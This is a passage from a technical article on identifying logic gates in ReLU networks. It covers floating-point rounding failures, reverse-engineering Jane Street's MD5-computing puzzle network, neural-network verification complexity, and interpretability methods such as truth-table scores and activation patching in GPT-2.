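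Low precision does much less damage to gates that keep every bit separate. A two-input AND only has to handle −1, 0 and 1, which all these formats represent exactly. Problems arise when a gate has very many inputs. If a unit adds 300 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Keeping the running total in float32 avoids this.

### How rounding breaks steps and clamps

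A step can fail in floating point even when its input is stored exactly. Park and colleagues analyse a step that separates 1 from the largest floating-point number below it, which requires a very steep ramp. In exact arithmetic, the step outputs 1 for every input from 1 upwards, but in floating point it does so only for inputs below 3. Between 3 and 5 its output switches between 0 and 2, and from 5 upwards it is 0. This happens because the inputs to the step's two ReLUs become so large that rounding distorts or erases the small difference between them. Park and colleagues fix this by first mapping the input to a value close to the threshold and on the same side of it.

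The clamp has the same weakness. Near 300, float16 numbers are 0.25 apart, so 300 − 1/3 rounds to 299.75 and 300 − 2/3 rounds to 299.25. The clamp returns three times the difference, which is 1.5 instead of the correct 1. For an input of 1,000, both subtractions round to 999.5 and the clamp returns 0. The mask doesn't prevent these errors, because it is designed to be 0 for inputs above 1.

Kim and Lee broke the protected AES-128 network by giving it an input value that it fails to round to 0 or 1. They recovered the first round key, and with it the whole AES-128 key, in 128 chosen queries. The attack succeeded in bfloat16, float16, float32 and float64, so higher precision does not remove the weakness.

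They block the attack with another clamp before the rounding step, which keeps every finite input between 0 and 1 in the network's number format. The clamp's formula matters. ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) are equal in exact arithmetic, and Zhang and Bölcskei use them as an example of equivalent networks with different numbers of layers. In float16, however, an input of 3,002 gives 2 with the first formula, because 3,001 rounds to 3,000, while the second correctly gives 1.

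The additional clamp does not change the cipher or the proof for exact arithmetic. Kim and Lee leave open whether anyone can prove the whole construction secure in finite precision. Such a proof would have to account for rounding in every layer and for the order in which each unit adds its inputs, because that order can change a floating-point sum.

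## Reading the gates in a hand-built network

Someone who receives a network of gates without its source code has to work backwards from the weights. The work goes roughly in this order:

1. List the distinct weights, the distinct biases and the number of inputs per unit.
2. Match rows of the weight matrices to known gates.
3. Merge or delete the units that add nothing.
4. Look for repeated blocks of layers, guess the algorithm, and search the network for its intermediate values.
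5. Test the guess, including on unusual inputs.

The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle that takes all five steps to solve. Its network takes up to 55 characters of text and passes them through 2,721 linear layers. The puzzle page suggests starting with the last two layers. Jane Street later described how one solver, a university student named Alex, reached the answer after several dead ends.

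*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a separate write-up, gives many of the exact numbers but dates the puzzle to February 2026 instead of February 2025. PromptLayer's *2025-03-10* (2025), a catalogue entry for the model, already lists the same file in a repository named after 10 March 2025.

### Inventory and signatures

The file holds 5,442 arrays, alternating between weights and biases. Dividing the length of a weight array by the length of its bias array gives the number of inputs to the layer, so 9,216 weights and 48 biases mean 192 inputs. The write-up describes recovering all the layers this way without loading the model in PyTorch, which is safer because a saved PyTorch file can contain code that runs when the file is loaded.

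Every sampled weight was an integer. Ordinary training almost never produces only integers, so Alex, too, concluded that somebody had designed the network. Integers are not proof by themselves, because engineers often round trained weights to save memory. Alex also grouped the units by their input weights and found only a handful of kinds, which is better evidence of design.

The constructions in the earlier sections then serve as a lookup table:

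| In the weights | Likely meaning | Assumption about the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One input with weight 1, bias 0 | copy | not negative |
| Weights of 1 and −1, bias equal to 1 minus the number of 1s | AND of literals, or NOT if the only weight is −1 | bits |
| Two rows with equal weights and biases one apart, outgoing weights 1 and −1 | step, or OR if the threshold is 1 and the inputs are bits | integers |
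| Three rows with equal weights and biases one apart, outgoing weights 1, −2, 1 | equality test | integers |
| Many such rows, outgoing weights 1, −2, 2, −2, … | parity, or the lowest bit of an integer | integers within range |
| Weights 1, 2, 4, 8, … | recomposition | bits |
| Weights 1, −T and T, with T halving from layer to layer | greedy bit extraction | an integer below twice the first T |
| Weight 1 on one input and a large M on another, bias −M | conditional copy | value no larger than M |
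| Identity matrix with its rows reordered | rotation | one bit per position |

Rescaling can hide a match. For a row that takes bits, the largest possible total is the bias plus the sum of the positive weights. If this total is positive, you can divide the whole row, including the bias, by it and multiply the outgoing weights by the same number. The unit is then an exact gate if every nonzero weight in the rescaled row has an absolute value of at least 1.

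The third column matters because some signatures overlap. The two-unit XOR has biases 0 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −2. These two units are the equality test for "the sum is 1" without its third unit, ReLU(x + y − 2), which two bits cannot activate. With three input bits, the same two units would output −1 when all three are on.

### The last two layers

The second-to-last layer has 48 units, and the last layer has a single unit with a bias of −15. Its weights are sixteen 1s, then sixteen −2s, then sixteen 1s. The 48 biases also form three groups of 16, and corresponding biases are −(t + 1), −t and −(t − 1) for some byte t. By the table, these are 16 equality tests, each comparing a byte v from the earlier layers with a stored byte t:

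ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

The middle group of biases gives the stored bytes directly. They are 199, 239, 101, 35, 60, 64, 170, 50, 194, 185, 172, 227, 117, 149, 250 and 124, or c7ef65233c40aa32c2b9ace37595fa7c in hexadecimal. The last unit's bias of −15 makes it an AND of the 16 tests, since the conjunction rule gives 1 − 16 = −15.

For wrong inputs, Jane Street reports an output of 0 and the write-up reports −15, because the write-up leaves out the ReLU after the last layer. Before that ReLU, the output is the number of matching bytes minus 15, so a wrong input gives a value between −15 and 0. The write-up also describes this value as "−15 or lower", which is incorrect. About one input in 16 should match at least one byte by chance and give −14 or more.

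The three groups do different jobs in the calculation, though any one of them reveals the target. The write-up also misdescribes them as redundant copies added for robustness. Without ReLU(v − t + 1), no test can output 1. Without ReLU(v − t), large wrong bytes push the sum far above 15 and the network accepts them. Only the ReLU(v − t − 1) units could be removed without changing the final answer. Bytes well above t would then score negative numbers instead of 0, but the last ReLU would output 0 in both cases.

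The usual gradient search, which nudges the input in whatever direction raises the output, also fails on this ending. Even with the last ReLU removed, a small change to v has no effect unless v is within 1 of the target, because the equality test is flat everywhere else. Solving the puzzle therefore means finding a text that makes the other 2,719 layers produce those 16 bytes.

### Simplifying without changing the function

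Alex spent hours trying to trace circuits by hand, then handed the network to an integer programming solver. Such a solver looks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, where some of the numbers must be whole. ReLU isn't linear, but one extra variable z, restricted to 0 or 1, can record whether a unit is off. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give the encoding. For a unit with total L and output y:

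L = y − s, y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − z), s ≤ Mz

If z is 0, s must be 0 and y equals L. If z is 1, y must be 0 and L equals −s. As in the conditional copy, M must be at least as large as any total that can occur, or the encoding rules out valid inputs.

The solver ran without finishing, so Alex set about shrinking the problem. In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units only copied a value. Four simplifications cover most of what a reader can do:

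| Simplification | Safe when | Failure otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Merge a copy with its source | the weight is 1, the bias is 0 and the input is never negative | a copy of −3 outputs 0 |
| Remove the ReLU and pass the weighted sum on | the total is never negative | x + y − 1 is −1 when both bits are off |
| Merge duplicates and add their outgoing weights | both the weights and the biases agree | equality tests vanish |
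| Delete a unit | the total is never positive | the unit's contribution is lost |

Merging copies is safe because the copied value is either the output of another ReLU or a character code, and neither can be negative. Jane Street's account justifies the merge by pointing out that all the values are integers, but that is irrelevant, since a copy unit passes on 0.7 correctly and turns the integer −3 into 0.

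The account's next rule removes the ReLU wherever all the incoming weights are positive, but the rule also needs a condition on the bias. For example, the AND unit has two positive weights, but its ReLU is essential because its bias is −1.

Its rule for merging duplicate units has to compare biases as well as incoming weights. The three units of an equality test have the same incoming weights and differ only in their biases. If the rule merged them, their outgoing weights would sum to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the whole network would reduce to a constant −15.

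The second and fourth simplifications require bounds on each unit's total, which bound propagation computes one layer at a time. The largest possible total is the bias, plus each positive weight times its input's upper bound, plus each negative weight times its input's lower bound. Swapping the upper and lower bounds gives the smallest. The true total always lies within these bounds, but they are often loose because the method treats the inputs as independent. In the two-unit half adder, u = ReLU(x + y) lies between 0 and 2 and v = ReLU(x + y − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so the method bounds u − 2v between −2 and 2, although its only actual values are 0 and 1.

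Passing a weighted sum straight to the next layer can also make a network denser. A unit with 20 inputs and 20 successors has 40 connections, and removing it can create 400 new ones. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) avoids this by replacing the units that never clip with a smaller set of merged units, whose size depends on the width of the next layer. In its small example, two units replace three.

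*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses linear dependence instead. Suppose three units compute x + y, y + z and x + 2y + z, and these sums are never negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The third is the sum of the first two, so you can remove it after adding its outgoing weights to theirs. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) speeds up the method by performing each operation once per layer rather than once per unit.

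Approximate merging would break an equality test in a hand-built network. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges units whose outputs are nearly proportional on a sample of inputs and which turn on for nearly the same inputs. That may be reasonable for a trained network, but an equality test depends entirely on the small difference between such units. For a target of 100, the outputs of neighbouring units in the triple have a correlation above 0.999 over the 256 possible bytes, and only one byte switches on one unit but not the other.

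Alex's exact reductions cut the program from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the integer programming solver still didn't finish. Bound propagation then showed that many units could only be 0 or 1, so Alex switched to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula had one variable for each value that each unit could take, so a unit ranging from 0 to 3 needed four. After a day the solver had reduced the initial 200,000 variables to 20,000, but it got no further.

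### Recognising MD5

Alex then asked what function a puzzle designer would choose to prevent search from working. A hash function was the natural candidate. The layer widths also suggested one, because they repeated exactly, in 32 periods of 48 layers. Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions use 32 blocks, and it answered that nearly all of them do.

The number of periods was a weak clue, because they cover 1,536 of the 2,721 layers and each of the 32 would have to contain two of MD5's 64 steps. The 16 target bytes are more informative, since an MD5 hash is 16 bytes long and a SHA-1 hash is 20. The differences between repeats can be even more informative. MD5 adds a different published constant in each step, starting with 3,614,090,360, and a reader who found those constants among the biases would hardly need more evidence.

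To identify the hash function, Alex ran strings through the network, hashed the same strings with ordinary programs, and compared the results with the values at the second-to-last layer. Adding t back to a middle unit's total, before the ReLU, gives the byte that the unit tests. MD5 matched and the other common functions didn't. Two unrelated 128-bit values agree by chance about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries, so even one match rules out coincidence. But a match doesn't establish that the network computes MD5 on every input, and this network doesn't.

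### Why the gates did not give the input

At this point Alex knew the function and the required output, but not the input. Reading gates recovers a program, but finding an input that produces a given output is a separate problem, and designers of hash functions try to make it infeasible. According to *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022), inverting full MD5 is "still not realistic". SAT solvers had inverted a version cut down to 28 of the 64 steps, for one hash in 2012 and for four in the 2022 paper. Alex's solver had been attempting all 64 steps, and no amount of simplifying the network would have made that feasible.

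The designer had left another way to solve the puzzle, through hints suggesting that the answer was two lowercase English words separated by a space, like the sample input "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words without success. A longer word list produced "bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton.

Reading the gates was still the most important step, because it replaced 2,721 matrix multiplications with a standard hash function that a computer can evaluate very quickly. The separate write-up describes a solution that uses only the last two layers and runs in about 1.2 seconds in total. But its word list came from Sutton's essay and the first phrase it tried was the answer, so the running time is weak evidence of how hard the puzzle was.

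The write-up also calls "bitter lesson" the only input that passes, which is almost certainly false. There are about 2 × 10⁶¹ strings of 31 printable characters and 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes. If MD5 spreads its inputs evenly, about 6 × 10²² of those strings should also produce the target hash, though nobody knows a practical way to find one.

### The length bug

Before finding the answer, Alex noticed that the network and MD5 disagreed on long inputs. To find out why, he had the language model Gemini write an ordinary MD5 program and recorded the sequence of values each variable took. He then searched each of the network's repeated blocks for units with the same values. Some ranges of units matched the bits of a variable exactly, and others held intermediate values from a calculation.

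Such a search needs several inputs, since two unrelated bits agree on any one input half the time. With 2 million units and 30 random inputs, about 0.002 units are expected to match a given bit by chance. Once the units had labels, Alex ran a long input and looked for the first place where the network and the program differed.

The fault was in the first seven layers, which compute the length of the text. MD5 adds this length, in bits, to the end of the message before hashing it. The network should have stored the length as four bytes, least significant first. A length of 384 bits would then be 128, 1, 0, 0, because 384 = 128 + 1 × 256. Instead, the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0 and then split the first "byte" into bits.

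The number 384 passes all seven tests of greedy extraction, from 128 down to 2. The network therefore subtracts 254 and leaves 384 − 254 = 130 as the lowest "bit":

| Characters | Length in bits | Correct bytes | Extracted "bits", lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 248 | 248, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 32 | 256 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 48 | 384 | 128, 1, 0, 0 | 130, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
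| 55 | 440 | 184, 1, 0, 0 | 186, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The third row is what Alex found in the network. Jane Street's account has the fault starting at more than 32 characters in one passage and at 256 bits or more in another. The second must be right, because 32 characters are 256 bits, and the number 256 is too large to fit in a byte.

Recomposition would not reveal this error, because the eight values for 384, weighted by 1, 2, 4 and so on, still add up to 384. The error causes problems when a gate receives 130 in place of a bit. Given 130 and two zeros, the three-unit full adder outputs a carry of 1 and a "sum bit" of 128. A gate-by-gate check would also miss the error, because each gate is correct for the inputs it was designed for. Bound propagation would have caught it without running the network, since 55 characters allow a length of 440 and the extraction circuit works only up to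 255.

The damage is limited because MD5 uses the word that holds the length in only four of its 64 steps. Alex wrote a modified MD5 that reproduced the network's behaviour on long inputs, hoping the flaw had been added deliberately to make the hash reversible. The modified version looked just as hard to reverse. When he reported the bug, Jane Street replied that it was unintentional.

### How hard the general problem is

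A cryptographic hash is an extreme case, but the question Alex put to the solvers is also hard for much simpler networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and output is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is easy to check, but every known method for finding one takes exponential time in the worst case.

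Their proof builds a network out of gates. It starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-literal clauses can be true. Take

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d).

Each clause fails for only one combination of its three variables, so one AND unit can detect the failure. The units are ReLU(1 − a − b − c), ReLU(a − b + c − 1) and ReLU(b − c − d). The readout is 3 minus their sum, which equals 3 exactly when every clause is true. The network can therefore output 3 if and only if the formula can be true. The conjunction rule is enough to read each gate from its weights, and all the difficulty comes from how the gates combine.

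The original proof had a gap. Its network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added a check that was supposed to force each input x close to 0 or 1:

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) must lie between 0 and ε.

Sälzer and Lange point out that this excludes nothing. With ε = 0.01 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0 and the input passes. They substitute ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only when x is exactly 0 or 1, and the proof then works. They also show that the problem stays hard with a single hidden layer. It also stays hard when the weights and biases take only three values, one negative, one zero and one positive, so simple weights don't guarantee that a network is easy to analyse.

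The difficulty comes from not knowing which units are on. Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and linear programming solves the rest efficiently. With n undecided units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. Simplifying first helps mainly because bound propagation can show that some units are always on or always off, and each one halves the maximum number of cases.

The algorithm in *Reluplex* postpones the choice by letting a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule. It repairs these violations and splits into two cases only when repair isn't enough. Katz and colleagues applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved several safety properties and found a real error in one network, though the check of one property timed out. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) builds on the same algorithm for networks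 that process images. Alex's reduced program had 75,000 nodes, 250 times the number of ReLU units in one of the aircraft networks.

### Turning weights into formulas

A less ambitious aim is to have a program write out what the network computes, without searching for any particular input. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, do this for networks with integer weights whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. The formulas use Łukasiewicz logic, which describes gates whose signals can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Their algorithm has three steps:

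1. Replace each ReLU with units that are limited to the range from 0 to 1. If a unit's total t can reach 2, then ReLU(t) becomes σ(t) + σ(t − 1), where σ(t) is t cut off below 0 and above 1. Larger ranges take more terms.
2. Turn each limited unit into a formula by lowering one weight by 1 at a time. If f contains x and g is f with x's weight lowered by 1, then σ(f) = (σ(g) OR x) AND σ(g + 1).
3. Substitute the formulas into one another, layer by layer.

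In the two-unit half adder, the algorithm finds named gates in a pair of units that have to be read together. Step 1 splits the unit u = ReLU(x + y), which is not a gate, into σ(x + y) + σ(x + y − 1). These two terms are x OR y and x AND y. The other unit, v, is x AND y, so the sum bit u − 2v is (x OR y) − (x AND y). Step 2 turns this difference into (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), the usual definition of XOR.

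This method becomes impractical for arithmetic, because the formulas can grow too long. If the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to m, its formula is guaranteed to contain at most 2ᵐ − 1 variables, counting repeats. For a row that recomposes a byte, m = 255. Hash functions add another problem, because step 3 writes out a shared value again each time the network uses it. Each of MD5's 64 steps uses the newest word at least twice, so a formula written out in full would at least double in length at every step.

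The formula's length also depends on how the designer arranged the network. For the triangle map applied eight times, the folding network gives a formula with 4⁸ = 65,536 variables. Zhang and Bölcskei estimate that a network with a single hidden layer computing the same function gives a formula with on the order of 2⁵¹² variables. In their experiments, they built deep networks from random formulas and extracted from each network a formula of almost the original length. So the method recovers a compact formula mainly when the network's layers already follow one. It extends to real-valued weights, but the formulas then contain arbitrary constants.

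Two readers may still extract different formulas from networks that compute the same function. Reordering units, rescaling them, and replacing a group of units within one layer with an equivalent group can't always turn one network into an equivalent one. For example, these changes can't turn ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) into ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which has one fewer layer. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Neural Networks by Many-Valued Logic*, prove that the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic provide the missing transformations. They rewrite a network's formula with the axioms and translate the result back into a network, much as Claude Shannon used Boolean algebra to redesign switching circuits.

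The theorem guarantees that a chain of rewrites exists, but not that anyone can find it quickly. We can add a final unit to the 3-SAT network above so that it outputs 1 when all the clauses are true and 0 otherwise. The formula can never be true exactly when this network is equivalent, on bits, to one that always outputs 0. A fast general test for equivalence would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

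## Testing whether a trained network contains a gate

The table of signatures works when the weights were set by hand and haven't changed since. Training rarely produces weights like these, even when a unit does compute a gate, so finding gates in a trained network requires measurements and interventions.

### Why the integers disappear

Rescaling is the easiest obstacle to remove. As in hand-built networks, multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by a positive number λ and dividing its output weights by λ leaves the network's output unchanged, a property that Zhang and Bölcskei call a scaling symmetry. Each unit has its own λ, and nothing in training favours the value that gives integers. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, can favour a different value. Suppose the AND unit ReLU(x + y − 1) has an output weight of 3. If the penalty includes the bias, it is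 smallest at λ = 1.316, where the unit becomes ReLU(1.316x + 1.316y − 1.316) with an output weight of 2.280. Dividing the input weights and bias by the largest value the sum inside the ReLU can take, which is 1.316 at x = y = 1, brings the integers back.

That division assumes inputs of 0 and 1, but a feature in a trained network may switch between other levels. If a unit has weight w on a feature whose two values are off and on, its effective weight is w × (on − off), and w × off is added to the bias. For example, if p and q were bits, the total inside ReLU(0.5p + 0.5q − 1.5) would never be positive, and a reader would delete the unit. If p and q switch between 0.5 and 2.5, the effective weights are both 1 and the effective bias is −1, so the unit is an exact AND.

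A feature can also be spread over many units. If turning x on raises 100 of a unit's inputs by 0.1 each, and the unit has a weight of 0.1 on each of them, its effective weight on x is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, although no single weight exceeds 0.1. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes layers that compute more features than they have neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several.

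Some features are less spread out across neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) examines individual neurons in a 500-node circuit that matches verbs to nouns, and finds some that track number or tense. Single neurons are therefore a reasonable place to start, but their labels are only approximate. For example, one neuron in that circuit responds before forms of "be" and also before some other verbs.

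### Measuring a truth table

The test has five steps:

1. Choose two candidate features, x and y, and decide what counts as 0 and 1 for each.
2. Collect inputs for all four combinations, and record the mean and the spread of the unit's output for each.
3. Rescale the four means so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. Compute the interaction score, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).
5. Change x and y inside the network, one at a time, and check that the unit and the later layers respond as the truth table predicts.

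The score has a simple meaning, because any function of two bits has the form

f(x, y) = a + bx + cy + I·xy

Here a is f(0,0), b and c are the changes from switching on x alone and y alone, and I is the interaction score. On bits, xy is x AND y, so the score is how much AND remains after subtracting the separate effects of the two inputs. OR is x + y − xy, and XOR is x + y − 2xy.

| Function | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | Score |
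|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum, rescaled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The score doesn't identify a gate by itself, so a report should give the four means along with it. NOR also scores 1, and "x and not y" scores −1, like OR. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on one feature reverses the sign. Means of 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 also give a score of 1, although no gate has that truth table.

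Two units show what the numbers look like in practice:

| x | y | ReLU(1.62x + 1.58y − 1.60) | Rescaled | ReLU(x + y − 0.3) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.58 | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

The unit with weights 1.62 and 1.58 is an AND with a leak of about 1%. After rescaling, its weight on y is 0.9875, just below the minimum of 1 for an exact gate, so the unit outputs 0.0125 instead of 0 when x is on and y is off. Whether the leak matters depends on the next layer. If a later unit adds up 80 such outputs, each with only x on, the leaks add up to 1, the same as the output of one AND with both inputs on.

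When x and y are bits, the unit ReLU(x + y − 0.3) equals 0.7x + 0.7y + 0.3xy, which is mostly a count of the inputs that are on, plus a small AND term.

Noise can make an exact gate look inexact. Suppose unrelated inputs add normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to the total x + y − 1 inside ReLU(x + y − 1). When one input is on, the total varies around 0 and ReLU sets negative totals to 0, so the mean output is 0.08 instead of 0. The score falls from 1 to 0.84. Recording the spread within each row helps reveal this noise. It can also show that a third feature is affecting the output, as when a unit with a mean of 1 outputs 0 half the time and 2 the other half.

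### When no single unit is the gate

Testing units one at a time can miss a gate altogether. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, of which only a few are on at once. In the trained network, each unit's weights take roughly two values, typically 0.1 and −0.25. For any pair x and y, the units fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05, and leaving out the other inputs, they behave as follows:

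| Group | Weights on x, y | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Group A is the only one that responds most strongly when both inputs are on, but its score is 0, so the AND comes entirely from the other three groups. Scores combine with the same coefficients as outputs, so the total score is 4(0 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 1. The test should therefore also cover weighted sums of units, such as the total input to a unit in the next layer.

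### Breaking and restoring the inputs

A truth table of averages shows correlations in the data. To find out what causes the output, researchers use activation patching. They run a network on one input, save some of its internal values, and write them over the corresponding values during a run on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions of patching. Noising starts from a clean run, in which the network shows the behaviour being studied, and inserts values from a corrupted run. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and inserts values from the clean one.

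Let x and y both be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If C is x AND y, corrupting either input in the clean run changes C to 0, but restoring only one input in the corrupted run leaves C at 0 because the other is still 0. If C is x OR y, corrupting only one input in the clean run leaves C at 1, and restoring either input in the corrupted run changes C back to 1.

These signatures contain the interaction score. Noising x moves the gate from f(1,1) to f(0,1), and denoising x moves it from f(0,0) to f(1,0). The drop in the first case minus the rise in the second is exactly the score:

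| Function | Drop when x is corrupted | Rise when x is restored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| x + y | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. When the corrupted prompt is random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because neither the head's output nor the word "Peace" is enough alone. They also suggest two more sets of prompts, "X Peace" and "Nobel Y", with a random word for X or Y, which correspond to the two rows of the truth table where only one input is true.

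Patching traces only the difference between two prompts, so the choice of prompts limits what it can find. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that handle which leader it is, but not those that represent that the answer is a country. A test of x therefore needs prompts that differ in x and as little else as possible.

OR gates in trained networks can be partial. In some language models, when researchers disable an attention head, a backup head takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If the backup adds nothing while the main head works, the four rescaled outputs are 0 with neither head, 0.7 with the backup only, 1 with the main head only and 1 with both. The score is −0.7, and disabling the main head lowers the output by 0.3, whereas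 with an exact OR it would have no effect.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turned the two patching signatures into a way of sorting connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They worked with circuits, meaning the subset of connections between a model's components that carries out a task. Their components are attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, not single ReLU units. They searched for a circuit by noising and again by denoising, kept about the same number of connections each time, and compared the results:

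- A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate.
- A connection found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate.
- A connection found by both belongs to an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently.

They repeated this with three search algorithms. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP estimates each connection's effect from a gradient, and EdgePruning learns which connections to keep. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component, 30 times per component, and measured the change in the model's output. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one.

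Part of this agreement follows from the labelling method, because a connection is labelled AND or OR according to whether noising it has an effect. The comparison between one and two removals is more informative.

A toy model shows why noising alone misses OR gates. Chen and colleagues fed the outputs of two attention heads, each equal to 1, into ReLU(s − 1) for AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − s) for OR, where s is the sum of the outputs. With noising, ACDC, EdgePruning and EAP all found both inputs of the AND gate. For the OR gate, ACDC and EdgePruning found only one input, and which one depended on the search order or the starting values. EAP found neither, because the gradient of the OR formula is 0 at s = 2.

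If a search keeps an arbitrary input of each OR gate, repeated searches should disagree. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches with different random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on the sentence task, pairs of noising circuits differed on more connections than pairs of circuits combining noising and denoising, by an average of 127 for ACDC, 14.5 for EAP and 509.5 for EdgePruning. The EdgePruning figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the combined circuit averages two separately learned sets of values, which should reduce random variation whether or not the model contains OR gates.

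The sorting also depends on the cut-off. For ReLU(x + y − 0.3), corrupting an input lowers the output by 1.0 and restoring one raises it by 0.7. With a cut-off of 0.8, both inputs would count as AND inputs, although the unit mostly counts how many inputs are on. Chen and colleagues recognise this risk and found that the errors stayed acceptable when both circuits had about the same number of connections. XOR has no category of its own, and its connections would count as ADDER because corrupting and restoring an input both change the output.

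The proportions of the gates reflect the algorithms more than GPT-2. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, whereas EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR connections. In the ACDC circuit for the sentence task, AND gates usually joined components with different functions, and OR gates joined components with the same function, as backups would. This pattern comes from one task and one algorithm. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical, because the combined circuits reproduce the model's behaviour only about as well as the noising circuits do.

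### Missing rows and correlated features

If one row of the truth table never occurs in the data, two functions always fit the other three. For example, if x is never on without y, x AND y has the same output as a copy of x on every input in the data. If (0,1) and (1,0) are both missing, four functions output 0 for (0,0) and 1 for (1,1): AND, OR, x and y.

Patching can create a missing row of the truth table, but the network may never have received that combination of inputs, so its response may not reflect how it normally works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make models behave abnormally, and recommends replacing words with similar ones. If the row can't occur naturally, it is safer to conclude only that the unit computes AND on the three rows that do occur.

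Correlated features cause a subtler error. Suppose a unit computes x AND z exactly, and z has the same value as y 90% of the time. Someone who tests x and y finds mean outputs of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 and a score of 0.8, which looks like a slightly leaky AND of x and y. They can expose the mistake by changing y while holding z fixed, which has no effect on the unit. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a feature from a network's internal values. A probe that seems to detect grammatical categories may instead be recognising individual words.

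### XORs that a probe can read

Probing for XOR in particular has caused a dispute. A linear probe is in effect a threshold unit, so it can't compute XOR from x and y alone. At best it gets three of the four rows of the truth table right, for instance by computing OR, which gives 75% accuracy if all rows are equally common. A probe that does much better suggests that the network has already combined x and y in some way.

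The forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024) confirmed the claim that language models represent XORs even of unrelated features, though it began as an attempt to refute it. Its experiments used LLaMA-2-13B and statements about the locations of cities, each with "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front and some with the word "not". Linear probes read the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, though the model has no obvious use for it. When the model's weights were shuffled, the probe's accuracy was at most 75%, so the XOR depended on something the model had learned.

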